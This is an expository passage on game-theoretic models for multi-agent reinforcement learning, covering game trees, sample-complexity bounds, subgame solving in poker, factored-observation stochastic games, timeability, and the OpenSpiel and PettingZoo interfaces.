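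The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. $V(0)$ is −1 because an empty pile means the opponent has just taken the last counter and won. Working upwards, $V(1) = V(2) = 1$ and $V(3) = -1$, and the pattern repeats, so the player to move loses at every multiple of three. From a pile of 30, the second player wins by always leaving a multiple of three.

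The whole calculation requires computing 31 values, each with at most two lookups. Backward induction on the full tree would visit about 3.5 million nodes and compute the value of a four-counter pile 196,418 times.

Q-learning benefits in the same way, because each update to a state improves the estimate for every path that leads there. Suppose both players choose at random for 10,000 games. About 3,300 of those games reach the state with four counters left and the first player to move, so a learner using a table of states can update its estimates there about 3,300 times. A table of histories spreads the same visits over 98,209 rows, or about one visit for every 30 rows. If the learner discovers in one row that taking one counter wins, the other 98,208 rows don't change.

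In games where both players see the state, a learner loses nothing by ignoring the path that led to it. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) uses this fact for two-player zero-sum Markov games, where the next state depends only on the current state and actions. A policy based on the state alone guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, including one that remembers the full history. Kalmár's result about script games is similar, but applies to games like chess, which have no randomness or simultaneous moves.

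The states in that paper include the time step, which removes loops without adding many states. With $S$ original states and $H$ steps, there are at most $SH$ time-indexed states. Different paths can still reach the same state if they take the same number of steps.

### How many games a learner needs

Researchers have proved bounds on how many games a learner must play to get close to an equilibrium. The usual target is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, where the two players' possible gains from switching to a best response add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

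Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, studied players who start without knowing the rules or the probabilities. Each player sees only its own information sets, actions and rewards. The proof assumes a zero-sum game of at most $H$ steps, perfect recall, and a tree structure, in which only one history leads to each state. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two players' numbers of information sets, and $A$ and $B$ their numbers of actions at each one. After $T$ games, the possible gains add up to at most about

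$$\frac{X\sqrt{A} + Y\sqrt{B}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of $H$. An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium therefore takes about $(X^2 A + Y^2 B)/\varepsilon^2$ games, so a game with ten times as many information sets could take a hundred times as long to learn.

That square turned out to be avoidable. In *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022), the number of games falls to about

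$$\frac{XA + YB}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The same paper proves that no algorithm can do much better on every game of this kind.

The improvement comes from better exploration. If both players in the 30-counter game choose uniformly at random, they take only twos once in 32,768 games on average, but only ones once in about 537 million. If they instead choose each action with probability proportional to the number of leaves beyond it, every line of play comes up on average once in 1,346,269 games. Bai and colleagues use a version of this idea, but it requires knowing the shape of the tree in advance.

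Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, removed that requirement, but doing so adds a factor of $H$ to the bound. They count actions more precisely, with $A_X$ and $B_Y$ as each player's total number of actions over all its information sets. With a known tree, their bound is $H(A_X + B_Y)/\varepsilon^2$, which matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

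One of the games behind the lower bound works like a combination lock. The learner makes $H$ choices in a row, with $A$ options each time, and gets a single reward at the end that depends on all of them. No algorithm can learn such a game quickly, because there are $A^H$ combinations, each a separate history, and trying one reveals nothing about the others.

More recent results still depend on the size of the tree. *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) considers a single learner whose opponents' moves are fixed in advance. The paper cites a known bound under which the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy drops below $\varepsilon$ after about $HA_X/\varepsilon^2$ games. With the paper's own algorithm, which also protects the players' data, the number of games needed still grows with $A_X$.

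Learning the payoffs throughout a game can be harder than learning to play it. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) gives an example in which $n$ players each choose between two actions without seeing the others' choices. Each player has one information set, but the table of continuation values (the payoffs to expect from each point onward) has $2n \cdot 2^n$ entries, or 20,480 for ten players. The paper proves that the number of rounds needed to learn the table grows almost in proportion to its size.

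For Markov games, the number of states $S$ takes the place of the number of information sets. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ samples for two-player zero-sum games once the number of samples is large enough. They count every step as a sample, so we divide by $H$ to get the number of games. They also give the corresponding lower bound for a single agent in an MDP. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results compare as follows:

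| Model | Games needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, shape unknown | $H^2(A_X + B_Y)/\varepsilon^2$ | Two players, zero-sum, perfect recall |
| Tree, shape known | $H(A_X + B_Y)/\varepsilon^2$ | The same |
| Markov game | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Two players, zero-sum, both see the state |
| MDP (lower bound) | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | One agent, which sees the state |

The bounds for models with states have higher powers of $H$, so the tree can have the better bound in a very small game. But the tree's bound grows much faster as the game gets larger. Doubling the pile from 30 counters to 60 multiplies the Markov game bound by about 16 and the bound for a known tree by about 3.7 million.

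These bounds are worst-case guarantees and don't predict actual performance. When Fiegel and colleagues ran four of the tree algorithms, the algorithms performed about equally well despite their different bounds. The comparison also applies only to games that both kinds of theorem cover, and Bai and colleagues point out that results for fully observed Markov games don't cover games with hidden information.

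In those games, information sets already merge many histories. Milec and colleagues report that Flop5 Hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em, has about 41 trillion nodes but only about 8 billion information sets per player. A bound based on information sets is therefore much better than one based on histories, although 8 billion is still a large number.

### Tasks that never end

Some reinforcement learning tasks have no natural end. Suppose a cleaning robot decides every minute, forever, which of two rooms to clean next. Two states and two actions describe the task. The unrolled game tree has $2^t$ histories after $t$ minutes and no leaves, so the textbook definition, which assigns payoffs to leaves, cannot assign any.

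One solution is to stop after a fixed number of steps. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, stopping after $T$ steps changes the return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping this below 0.01 takes 917 steps, so the robot's tree would have $2^{917}$, or about $10^{276}$, leaves. Value iteration reaches the same accuracy in 917 passes over the two states, which takes 3,668 small calculations.

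Another solution is to add, after each step, a chance node that ends the game with probability $1 - \gamma$. The probability of still playing after $t$ steps is then $\gamma^t$, so the expected undiscounted total reward equals the expected discounted return in the original task. The tree is still infinite, but play ends with probability 1.

Kovařík and colleagues list three ways to ensure that a game ends: have finitely many states and no loops, make endless play vanishingly unlikely, or limit the number of steps. The second is useful for Pig. In the earlier two-dice version, each roll has an 11/36 chance of including a 1, which ends the turn without points. Two players who always roll once and then stop could go on forever without scoring, but the probability of ten scoreless turns in a row is only $(11/36)^{10}$, or about 0.000007.

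Backward induction can't start on an infinite tree because there is no last move. Value iteration can instead start from any guess, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) reports that learning algorithms for endless zero-sum Markov games need a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and extends this guarantee to games with continuous states and finitely many actions.

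The textbook definition of a game tree doesn't include a discount factor either. In a finite game, we can build discounting into the payoffs, because each leaf's history shows how long play took. For example, a win after $t$ turns could pay $\gamma^t$. But this changes what the players want. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain win after 100 turns is worth about 0.37, so a player would prefer a gamble with a 50% chance of winning immediately and a 50% chance of a draw worth 0.

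Lanctot and colleagues leave discounting out of OpenSpiel's returns because most of its games end, but each learning agent can apply a discount if necessary. An agent that does so may be learning a slightly different game from the one OpenSpiel scores it on.

OpenSpiel also allows some games to contain loops, including MDPs and Markov games. Its interface only has to produce the next state from the current one, so Q-learning still works when a game has loops. A program that tried to visit every history of such a game would never finish.

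### Merging histories again

A program need not treat every history separately, even though the formal model does. Chess programs have long used transposition tables, which store the value of each position they have searched. When another order of moves leads to the same position, the program looks up the value instead of searching again. In the 30-counter game, a transposition table reduces the search from 3.5 million nodes to at most 60 positions.

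The stored value is reliable only if the description of the position includes everything the rules depend on. A chess position that has occurred twice before may be worth less to the winning player than it was the first time, because the opponent could claim a draw. Programs that leave the repetition count out of the table save a lot of computation but can occasionally get a value wrong.

One can also merge histories in the model itself, by putting all histories with the same state into one information set. This violates perfect recall, because the player no longer knows which moves it made to get there. The forgotten moves are irrelevant in the counter game, but the theorems of Kozuno et al. and Bai et al. no longer apply, because both require each information set to have a single history of the player's own observations and actions.

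Whether merging histories is harmless depends on the game. Kovařík and colleagues mention research on cooperative agents in which histories are merged without losing anything, and compare it to a well-behaved class of games with imperfect recall. Coarser merging leaves fewer cases to learn but can make the best policy impossible to express.

The third option is to keep the histories separate but learn a function that estimates values from their features. A neural network given the number of counters left can apply what it learned on one path to all the others. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the equilibrium method described earlier, normally keeps a table with a row for each information set. Regression CFR replaces the table with a learned function, and Deep CFR uses neural networks to extend this to much larger games.

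Milec and colleagues' method combines the two. Their agents play a batch of games, such as 10,000, and record what they learn in a table of at most 100,000 rows. The program then fits a function, usually a large collection of decision trees, to the table and empties the table for the next round. The function provides values for states that aren't in the table.

They also tested how well such functions handle situations missing from their training. In Leduc poker, they removed every state with a particular combination of cards, such as a jack and a king. Both Deep CFR and their variants, which use a separate function for each betting sequence, did worse than when trained on all states, but the variants still did much better than Deep CFR. When the missing combination was two queens, Deep CFR failed to learn a coherent strategy, and the variants' results varied widely between runs.

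A learned function can share experience between histories, but it has to infer which ones are alike, and it can be wrong. The bounds in the table above don't cover this approach because they apply only to learners that store separate values for each state or information set.

### When the path matters

With hidden information, merging histories that look alike can cost a player money. Suppose your poker opponent is equally likely to have a strong hand, which beats yours, or a weak one, which loses to it. The pot contains 10 chips, and the opponent bets 5 more, as it would with any hand. If you call, you lose 5 chips against a strong hand and gain 15 against a weak one, so calling is profitable on average if the chance of a weak hand is above 1/4.

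The pot could have reached 10 chips in two ways. The opponent may have raised, which it does with 80% of strong hands and 20% of weak ones. In that case its hand is weak with probability 0.2, and folding is better. Or you may have raised and the opponent called, which it does equally often with either kind of hand. In that case its hand is weak with probability 0.5, and calling is better.

A learner that recorded only its own cards and the size of the pot would merge these cases. If the two cases were equally common, it would always call and gain an average of 2 chips. A learner that remembered the betting would fold in the first case and call in the second, gaining an average of 2.5 chips.

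Here the player needs only its own record of observations and actions, not the full history, which includes the opponent's cards. A summary can replace that record if it gives the right probabilities for what the player can't see. But those probabilities depend on the opponent's policy, so a summary that works against one opponent may fail against another.

Outside zero-sum games, the past can matter even when nothing is hidden. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the tit-for-tat policy copies the other player's previous move, which can help cooperation develop (Murphy). If the state doesn't include earlier moves, every round looks the same, and a policy based only on the state can't reward cooperation or punish defection. Adding the previous round's moves to the state is enough for tit-for-tat and takes much less memory than storing the full history.

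Keeping histories separate also makes the mathematics simpler. In the four-counter game, let $p$ be the probability that the first player opens by taking one counter. Suppose the second player then takes two with probability $q$, or takes one with probability $r$ if the first player opened by taking two. The probability of reaching the state with one counter left and the first player to move is

$$pq + (1 - p)r$$

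In the tree, the two terms belong to different nodes, and each is a product of one factor from each player. Bai and colleagues use this separation, along with perfect recall, to write the expected payoff as a linear function of each player's factors when the other player's policy is fixed. Their algorithms and proofs rely on this linear form. Once paths merge, a state's probability is a sum over all the ways of reaching it and no longer splits into one factor per player.

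## What does the tree leave out about who saw what, and when?

A game tree records everything the players do, but only part of what they know. The standard definition gives a player information sets only at the histories where that player moves. In Kuhn poker, the second player looks at its card before the first player acts, but the tree has no information set describing what the second player knows until the first player has passed or bet.

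This gap doesn't change any policy's payoff, because players can use their knowledge only when they act. But it causes problems for programs that search during play, because they often have to reason about what an opponent knows while waiting to act.

*Problems with the EFG formalism* (Kovarik and Lisy, 2019) illustrates the gap with a small betting game. A referee draws a card, A or B, and shows it to both players. The first player has one second to bet a dollar or give up, and then the second player has one second to do the same. The first player wins all the bets if the card is A, and the second if it is B.

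The second player therefore has two seconds to think about the card. If the rules make the second player keep its eyes closed until its turn, it has only one second, but the tree has exactly the same histories, information sets and payoffs.

The standard tree specifies what a player knows only when it is that player's turn to move. In most real games, players also observe things during other players' turns.

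### Solving one part of a game

A chess program can search from the current position and ignore branches that play can no longer reach. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that, with hidden information, the best policy in one part of the game can depend on the policies in parts that play never reached. They first approximate a policy for the whole game, then improve it by solving smaller parts, called subgames, as play reaches them. This method was a key component of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

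To solve a subgame, a program first has to decide which histories belong to it. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives an example in which the only possible deals are (A, A), (K, A), (K, K) and (Q, Q), with the first player's card listed first.

Suppose you are the first player and have an ace. The second player must also have an ace, so you know which deal occurred. But a second player with an ace doesn't know whether you have an ace or a king, so its policy depends on what you would do with a king. If you had a king, the second player might have a king too. You therefore have to consider three of the four deals, all except (Q, Q).

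This chain of reasoning ends at common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Common knowledge can be difficult to work out, so programs usually rely on public information, such as a card placed face up or a remark to the whole table. Everyone receives this information, and it is obvious to everyone that the others have received it too.

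Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with an airport pickup. You may know that a friend would gladly pick you up, and the friend may know that you would like a lift, but if you haven't talked about it, you should probably take a taxi.

In Schmid's card game, the only public information is that the players have received their cards, so a program that uses it has to consider all four deals. That is one more than necessary, but the program doesn't have to follow the chain of reasoning. In typical versions of poker, both methods give the same set of histories.

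The program also needs the probability of each history, which depends on earlier play. Schmid points out that it can calculate these from how likely each player was to play this way with each possible hand, because the chance factors are fixed. Before any shared cards appear in two-player hold'em, this takes 1,326 numbers per player, or 2,652 in total, instead of one for each of the 1,624,350 deals. Poker players call such a list of probabilities a range.

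The program can use the public information and both ranges to set up a smaller game. This game starts with a chance node that deals the hands with the right probabilities and then continues under the original rules.

Solving this smaller game isn't always safe. Suppose a program plays second in rock-paper-scissors and assumes that the first player chooses each option with probability 1/3. Every reply then earns zero on average, so "always rock" is a correct solution to the smaller game. But an opponent who expects rock can play paper and win every time.

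Programs prevent this by adding decisions at the start of the subgame that let the opponent take a fixed payoff instead of playing on. If the new policy gave the opponent too much with some hand, the opponent would play on with that hand, and the solver would have to correct the policy. In the "resolving gadget", a common version of this method, the program adds one information set for each of the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame, according to *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). When the opponent isn't the player to move at the start of the subgame, the standard tree doesn't contain the opponent information sets that the method needs.

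The same paper distinguishes methods that consider every history consistent with the public information from newer "knowledge-limited" methods that consider only some of them. Both need information about what the players know when it isn't their turn.

### Trying to recover the missing information

A poker bot's programmers can add this information by hand because they know which cards are face up. Kovařík and colleagues argue that this reliance on hand-added information has made poker search methods hard to apply to other games. They would prefer an algorithm that works from the formal model alone, as many algorithms for games like chess do.

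In general, no algorithm can recover this information from the standard tree. The two versions of the betting game have the same tree, so an algorithm given only the tree can't determine whether the second player's eyes are open. Kovařík and colleagues also describe two games that share a tree but differ in both the players' information and the public information.

One could still adopt a rule that always gives an answer, such as the cautious assumption that players learn nothing new between their turns. Kovařík and colleagues tested the best existing rule of this kind on limit Texas hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed. They followed a line of play in which both players make only the default bets. The players see every bet and every shared card, so one would expect 12 separate public situations along this line. The rule produces only five, and they don't match the rounds of the game.

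This happens because the rule treats everything between a player's move and that player's next turn as one situation, even if the dealer turns over a card in the meantime. The two players' waiting periods overlap, and a public situation has to contain each waiting period in full, so situations from different rounds merge.

The opposite rule is to assume that players learn everything as early as possible. This would be wrong for the player with closed eyes. It also doesn't always give a single answer. Kovarik and Lisy found games with several ways to fill in the missing information, none of which can give the players more information without contradicting the tree. They set out to repair the extensive form but ended up recommending a model with observations built in.

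### Factored-observation stochastic games

Kovařík and colleagues' proposal is the factored-observation stochastic game (FOSG), which has these components:

- a set of players, $1, \ldots, N$;
- a set of world states, including an initial state;
- a player function $p(w)$, which gives the players who act in state $w$. There can be one, several or none;
- the legal actions for each of those players;
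- a transition function $\mathcal{T}(w, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state after the players' combined action $a$;
- a reward function $\mathcal{R}_i(w, a)$ for each player $i$;
- an observation function, which produces a private observation for each player and a public observation for everyone.

After each step, every player receives a private observation and the public one, and can tell them apart. "Factored" refers to this split. If we remove the public and private labels but keep the observations, we get an ordinary POSG in which the players have the same choices and knowledge.

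A player's information state is the sequence of everything it has observed and done. The public state is the sequence of public observations. In Kuhn poker, each player's card is a private observation and the betting is public. Suppose the first player has the 2, the second has the 1, and the first player bets:

| Point of view | What it includes | Possible histories |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Both cards and the bet | (2, 1, bet) |
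| First player | The 2 and the bet | (2, 1, bet), (2, 3, bet) |
| Second player | The 1 and the bet | (2, 1, bet), (3, 1, bet) |
| Public | The bet | All six deals, followed by a bet |

It is the second player's turn, so the standard tree contains only that player's information set. An augmented tree also contains the first player's information set and the public set. It gives every player an information set at every history, including at other players' turns and at the end of the game. Each information set lies inside a single public set, so a program can use the public sets to divide the game into parts.

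Kovařík and colleagues proved two theorems about how FOSGs relate to trees. They unroll a FOSG as described earlier, writing simultaneous moves as hidden turns.

The first theorem covers augmented trees. Every FOSG unrolls into one with perfect recall, because a player's record of observations and actions only gets longer. Conversely, every augmented tree with perfect recall comes from some FOSG, provided that no public set contains both a history and a continuation of it. Trees from FOSGs always meet this condition, because players observe something at every step, even if only that a step has passed, so they can count the steps.

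By the second theorem, every FOSG gives a standard tree with perfect recall that is also "timeable", which means roughly that its moves can be assigned times without revealing hidden information. Conversely, every timeable standard tree with perfect recall comes from some FOSG. The tree may first need dummy chance nodes so that each move takes exactly one time step, but adding them at most squares the number of histories.

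Different FOSGs can still produce the same standard tree, as the two versions of the betting game do. This makes no difference to algorithms that don't depend on the missing information. For example, counterfactual regret minimisation finds the same policies in a FOSG as in its standard tree, as long as players' observations let them work out the rewards they have received so far.

A program that searches a FOSG still has to get the ranges from somewhere. Kovařík and colleagues supply them as an extra public observation at the start of the smaller game, which they admit seems "somewhat unprincipled". The basic model also has no label for information that only some players share. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards except their own. Kovařík and colleagues suggest adding a separate observation for each group of players.

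### A game that players with clocks can't play

The timeability condition rules out some trees that look ordinary. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2018) gives the example of a game in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether it went first, and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

Each player has one information set, containing a history where it goes first and another where it goes second. The player can't tell the two histories apart, so every policy has an expected payoff of 1/2.

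But suppose we ask one player at one o'clock and the other at two o'clock. If the players know this schedule and have a clock, they will both guess correctly. To play the game as the tree describes it, we would need a schedule that doesn't reveal the order.

No fixed schedule can do this, because each player's turn would have to come at the same time whether that player went first or second. But player 1's time has to be earlier than player 2's if the coin lands heads, and later if it lands tails.

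Random times don't solve the problem either. If the time of a player's turn reveals nothing about the coin, it must have the same probability distribution after heads as after tails, and therefore the same average. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two players' average times, with at least one unit of time between turns. Player 1 moves first after heads, so $m_1 + 1 \le m_2$. Player 2 moves first after tails, so $m_2 + 1 \le m_1$. Adding these gives $2 \le 0$, which is impossible.

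We could avoid the problem by asking both players at once, since neither needs to know the other's answer. To rule this out, Jakobsen and colleagues change the game so that the second player gets a question only if the first guesses correctly.

Formally, a game is timeable if we can give every history a time at least one unit later than the history before it, with the same time for all histories in an information set. There is a simple test for this:

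1. Draw one point for each information set, and one for each chance node.
2. Draw an arrow from one point to another if a move can lead directly from the first to the second.
3. Check whether any path along the arrows returns to its starting point.

The game is timeable exactly when the arrows form no cycle, because we can then give each point a time so that every arrow leads to a later one. In the coin game, heads gives an arrow from player 1's information set to player 2's, and tails gives the reverse arrow, so the game is not timeable. If player 1 plays only after heads, the second arrow disappears. We can then ask player 1 to move at time 1 and player 2 at time 2, even after tails, when only player 2 plays.

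The test takes time proportional to the size of the tree. *Time Structure in Infinite Extensive Games* (Luckraz, 2026) extends this approach to infinite games, but uses a weaker condition that gives two information sets the same time if each can come before the other. The coin game would meet this condition, although one player still has to answer after the other.

### Hiding the order with a random start

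Jakobsen and colleagues still come close to the intended game by picking a whole number $i$ at random from 1 to $N - 1$, then asking the first player at time $i$ and the second at time $i + 1$. A player asked at time 1 must be first, and a player asked at time $N$ must be second. Any time in between is equally likely for either position, so a player asked then learns nothing about their position.

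Neither player learns anything if $i$ is between 2 and $N - 2$, which has probability

$$\frac{N - 3}{N - 1}$$

This is about 0.78 for $N = 10$ and 0.98 for $N = 100$. Each player sees a revealing time with probability $1/(N-1)$ and otherwise has to guess, so its expected payoff is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(N - 1)}$$

or about 0.505 for $N = 100$.

In any game, let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the probability of any set of observed times can differ between two histories in the same information set. In the coin game, $\varepsilon = 1/(N-1)$. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that when payoffs are between 0 and 1, a player with at most $m$ turns can gain at most $m\varepsilon$ from watching the clock. They also prove that every finite game with perfect recall has random schedules that make $\varepsilon$ as small as we like.

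However, the schedule can take a long time. A player with two turns can measure the gap between them, and a player with three can compare the two gaps, so shifting the starting time is no longer enough. The gaps have to be random too, and in Jakobsen and colleagues' construction, each extra move makes the total time exponentially longer.

For some games, no schedule can avoid this kind of growth. For every whole number $r \ge 1$, Jakobsen and colleagues prove that there is a game with $16r + 3$ players, each with at most $3r$ turns, that needs at least

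$$\underbrace{2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot^{\cdot^{2}}}}}}_{r \text{ twos}}{}^{{}^{1/\varepsilon}}$$

units of time, where $1/\varepsilon$ is the exponent at the top of the tower. The bound applies once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and how small depends on $r$. For a sense of scale, with $r = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives $2^{2^{100}}$, a number with about $4 \times 10^{29}$ digits. The games in the proof are artificial, since the players have no choices to make and only see when their turns come.

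Some games would still need this much time even if we could make the players' clocks run fast or slow by any factor up to a fixed limit. But if the possible distortion grew without limit over longer periods, we could time every game exactly.

### Do such games exist outside the formalism?

Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that a game that isn't exactly timeable can't model any real strategic situation, because nobody could enforce its information sets. They suggest that theorists keep the extensive form but assume timeability, as they often assume perfect recall. Kovařík and colleagues describe this as the view that untimeable games are an artefact of the formalism, and designed the FOSG to exclude such games.

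They also mention a milder kind of untimeable game. Suppose one player can keep eating cookies for as long as a die keeps landing on six, and the other player mustn't find out how long this took. This game has no cycle, but any fixed time for the other player's turn might come too early.

The argument assumes that players notice time passing, which is safe to assume for people and for robots acting in the physical world but less convincing for software. A program that runs only on its own turn, with no clock or step counter, could play the coin game exactly as the tree describes. The OpenSpiel loop shown earlier works much like this, because it calls a player's policy only when that player has to move.

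A program's memory can also be erased. Jakobsen and colleagues note that researchers comparing two poker bots sometimes do this and then replay the same hands with the roles reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. Human players can't forget the cards, so matches between people and computers have generally used two people in separate rooms, each playing against a copy of the bot. Both rooms use the same hands, but the bot in one room gets the cards that the human gets in the other.

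In a FOSG, even a program without a clock could solve the coin game, because it receives an observation at every step and can count the steps. Kovařík and colleagues say that dropping the assumption of an observation at every step would let the model represent untimeable games, but they doubt that this would be desirable. It would also complicate the definitions, since an information set could then contain both a history and its continuation.

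## Which models do reinforcement learning researchers use instead, and what do they gain?

The FOSG adds the observations that the tree leaves out, but most researchers who train several agents together use neither model. Terry and colleagues gave three reasons, which differ greatly in strength, for not basing PettingZoo on the tree. The tree is complicated to use, its formal definition allows rewards only at the end of the game, and OpenSpiel, the main library built on it, doesn't accept continuous actions such as a steering angle.

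### Complexity for users

In Gym, the single-agent library that PettingZoo imitates, a program passes the latest observation to its policy and the chosen action to `step`, which returns the next observation, the reward and whether the run is over. OpenSpiel users also have to check for chance nodes, sample their outcomes and look up the legal actions. PettingZoo's *AEC API*, the current guide to the library's main interface, warns that people who sample chance outcomes by hand can make mistakes or mishandle the random seed, the number that makes a random run repeatable.

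The complaint is fair, but a programmer can fix the problem for everyone by writing one wrapper. Shimmy, a compatibility package, has a wrapper that converts OpenSpiel games into PettingZoo environments. If a wrapper draws the chance outcomes itself, the user's loop becomes simpler, but the learner no longer gets the probabilities it would need to compute an exact best response.

Terry and colleagues define an extensive-form game with seven components and their own alternative with eleven, so the extensive-form game is no more complicated on paper. Its real disadvantage is that it is unfamiliar to reinforcement learning researchers, who already think in terms of states, steps and observations. Few of them picture an environment as a set of histories.

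### Rewards before the end

Many environments pay rewards along the way, and the textbook tree has payoffs only at its leaves. We can get around this by adding up the rewards on each path. Let $r_i(h, a)$ be player $i$'s reward when action $a$ follows history $h$, and define the payoff at each leaf as

$$u_i(z) = \sum_{(h,a) \text{ on the path to } z} r_i(h, a)$$

The expected total reward under policies $\pi$ is then

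$$\sum_{z \in Z} \eta^{\pi}(z) \sum_{(h,a) \text{ on the path to } z} r_i(h, a) = \sum_{z \in Z} \eta^{\pi}(z)\, u_i(z)$$

which is the expected utility from the leaf payoffs. This holds for every combination of policies, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same too. For a game theorist, nothing is lost.

With only the leaf payoff, a learner can no longer tell when each reward arrived. Suppose an agent plays 100 unrelated rounds, and in each round "left" pays 1 with probability 0.6 and "right" pays 1 with probability 0.4. If the agent sees the first round's result separately, it needs to try each action about 190 times in that round to estimate the difference between their average payoffs with a typical error of 0.05. If it sees only the total, the other 99 rounds add enough noise that it needs about 20,000 tries of each.

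Q-learning has a related problem. Suppose a game consists of ten moves in a row, all the estimates start at zero, and the program updates them in the order of play. With one payoff at the end, the first game changes only the estimate for the last move. The second game also changes the estimate for the ninth move. The first move's estimate doesn't change until the tenth game. With a reward after every move, all ten estimates can change in the first game.

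Moving rewards to the end also makes states harder to merge. In the 100-round example, if each round gives its own reward, the state only needs to include the round number, so the agent has to choose in 100 states. If the reward comes only at the end, the state must also include the total so far to predict it, which raises the number to $1 + 2 + \cdots + 100 = 5{,}050$. The tree already has separate nodes for these cases, so the increase affects only state-based learners.

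Limiting rewards to the end of the game is mathematically harmless, and the limit is easy to lift in practice. Terry and colleagues acknowledge that software can work around it, although they don't consider that ideal. In OpenSpiel, `rewards()` returns what each player has received since it last acted, and `returns()` gives the totals since the start, so a game can give rewards after every move. Chess has no early rewards under any model because its rules score only the result.

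### Continuous actions

Terry and colleagues say that OpenSpiel lacks continuous actions because its developers chose to leave them out, not because the extensive form excludes them. The formal definition their paper reproduces sets no limit on how many actions can follow a history, although a program can't list continuous actions, just as it can't list continuous chance outcomes.

The software still has this restriction. In OpenSpiel, each game has a fixed number of distinct actions, numbered from zero. There are 9 for tic-tac-toe, 362 for Go (the 361 points of the board and a pass) and 4,672 for chess. This number also sets the width of a neural network's output layer, which has one output per action. OpenSpiel's *Guidelines* still list "structured action spaces", in which an action could have several parts, among the features the developers would like someone to add.

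Rounding continuous actions helps when an action has few parts. A car with 100 steering angles and 100 throttle settings has 10,000 actions, about twice as many as chess. But a robot arm with seven joints and 10 settings for each has 10 million. PettingZoo accepts continuous actions without rounding, and it also accepts text.

### Everyone acts at once

The usual alternative to the tree is the POSG, introduced earlier in words. Writing $T$ for the transition function, its formal definition has these components:

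- a set of states $S$, with an initial state $s_0$;
- a number of agents, $N$, and a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$, which gives the probability of each next state after the agents' combined actions;
- a reward function $R_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_N, s')$ for each agent;
- a set of observations $\Omega_i$ for each agent, and a function $O_i(\omega \mid a_i, s')$ that gives the probability of each one.

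The model is an MDP if it has one agent that sees the state, and a stochastic game if it has several agents that all see the state. If the agents can't see everything but share a single reward, it is a decentralised POMDP, a common model of teamwork.

The code for a POSG follows directly from its definition. It works like a Gym program, except that `step` takes a list of actions and returns lists of observations and rewards, instead of one of each. Researchers can therefore reuse single-agent methods with few changes, which is the POSG's main advantage.

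In this format, a chess player has to pass on the opponent's turn, and the state has to include whose turn it is. A game with 40 moves by each side takes 80 steps and 160 actions, half of them passes. The programmer has to filter the passes out of the training data, or half the network's examples will come from steps where it had no choice. Letting both players make real moves at every step would be worse, because Black would have to choose a reply before seeing White's move.

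Some programmers instead use the single-agent Gym interface and alternate which player the program controls. Terry and colleagues find that this doesn't extend well beyond two players. In the card game Uno, for example, one card reverses the order of play, so the program needs a way to determine who plays next.

Agents that join or leave are also a problem, because the definition fixes the number of agents, $N$. If a character in a video game dies, the programmer can keep it in the list and have it pass until the game ends, or remove it and make sure the learning code can handle lists that change length. PettingZoo's *Parallel API*, a secondary interface based on the POSG, removes such agents and labels each entry with the agent's name so that the code can't confuse them.

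A game tree handles both problems more easily. Its player function assigns one player to each decision node, so nobody has to pass, and an eliminated player is assigned no further nodes. But the set of players still has to include everyone who might appear.

### One agent at a time

Terry and colleagues proposed the agent environment cycle (AEC) game, which keeps the POSG's states, observations and frequent rewards but lets only one agent act at each step. Besides the $N$ ordinary agents, it has an environment agent, numbered 0. Its other components are:

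- a set of states, with an initial state, and a set of actions for each agent. The environment agent has only a single "null" action;
- a transition function $T_i(s, a)$ for each ordinary agent, which gives exactly one next state;
- a transition function $T_0(s' \mid s)$ for the environment agent, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a finite set of possible rewards for each agent, and a reward function that gives the probability of each one after any agent's action;
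- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each one in each state;
- a next-agent function $\nu(j \mid s, i, a)$, which gives the probability that agent $j$ acts next after agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$.

In chess, turns cycle from White to the environment, then to Black, then back to the environment. In Uno, $\nu$ skips a player or reverses the order when someone plays a Skip or Reverse card. Since $\nu$ can also be random, the modeller doesn't need a separate coin toss to decide who starts.

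A shortened version of PettingZoo's loop looks like this:

```python
for agent in env.agent_iter():
    obs, reward, ended, cut_off, _ = env.last()
    finished = ended or cut_off
    env.step(None if finished else policy(obs, agent))
```

Here `agent_iter()` supplies the next agent to act, and `last()` returns that agent's current observation and the reward it has collected since its previous turn. An agent must wait for this reward because other agents' actions may contribute to it. If White makes a move that allows checkmate, White receives the −1 only after Black plays the mating move.

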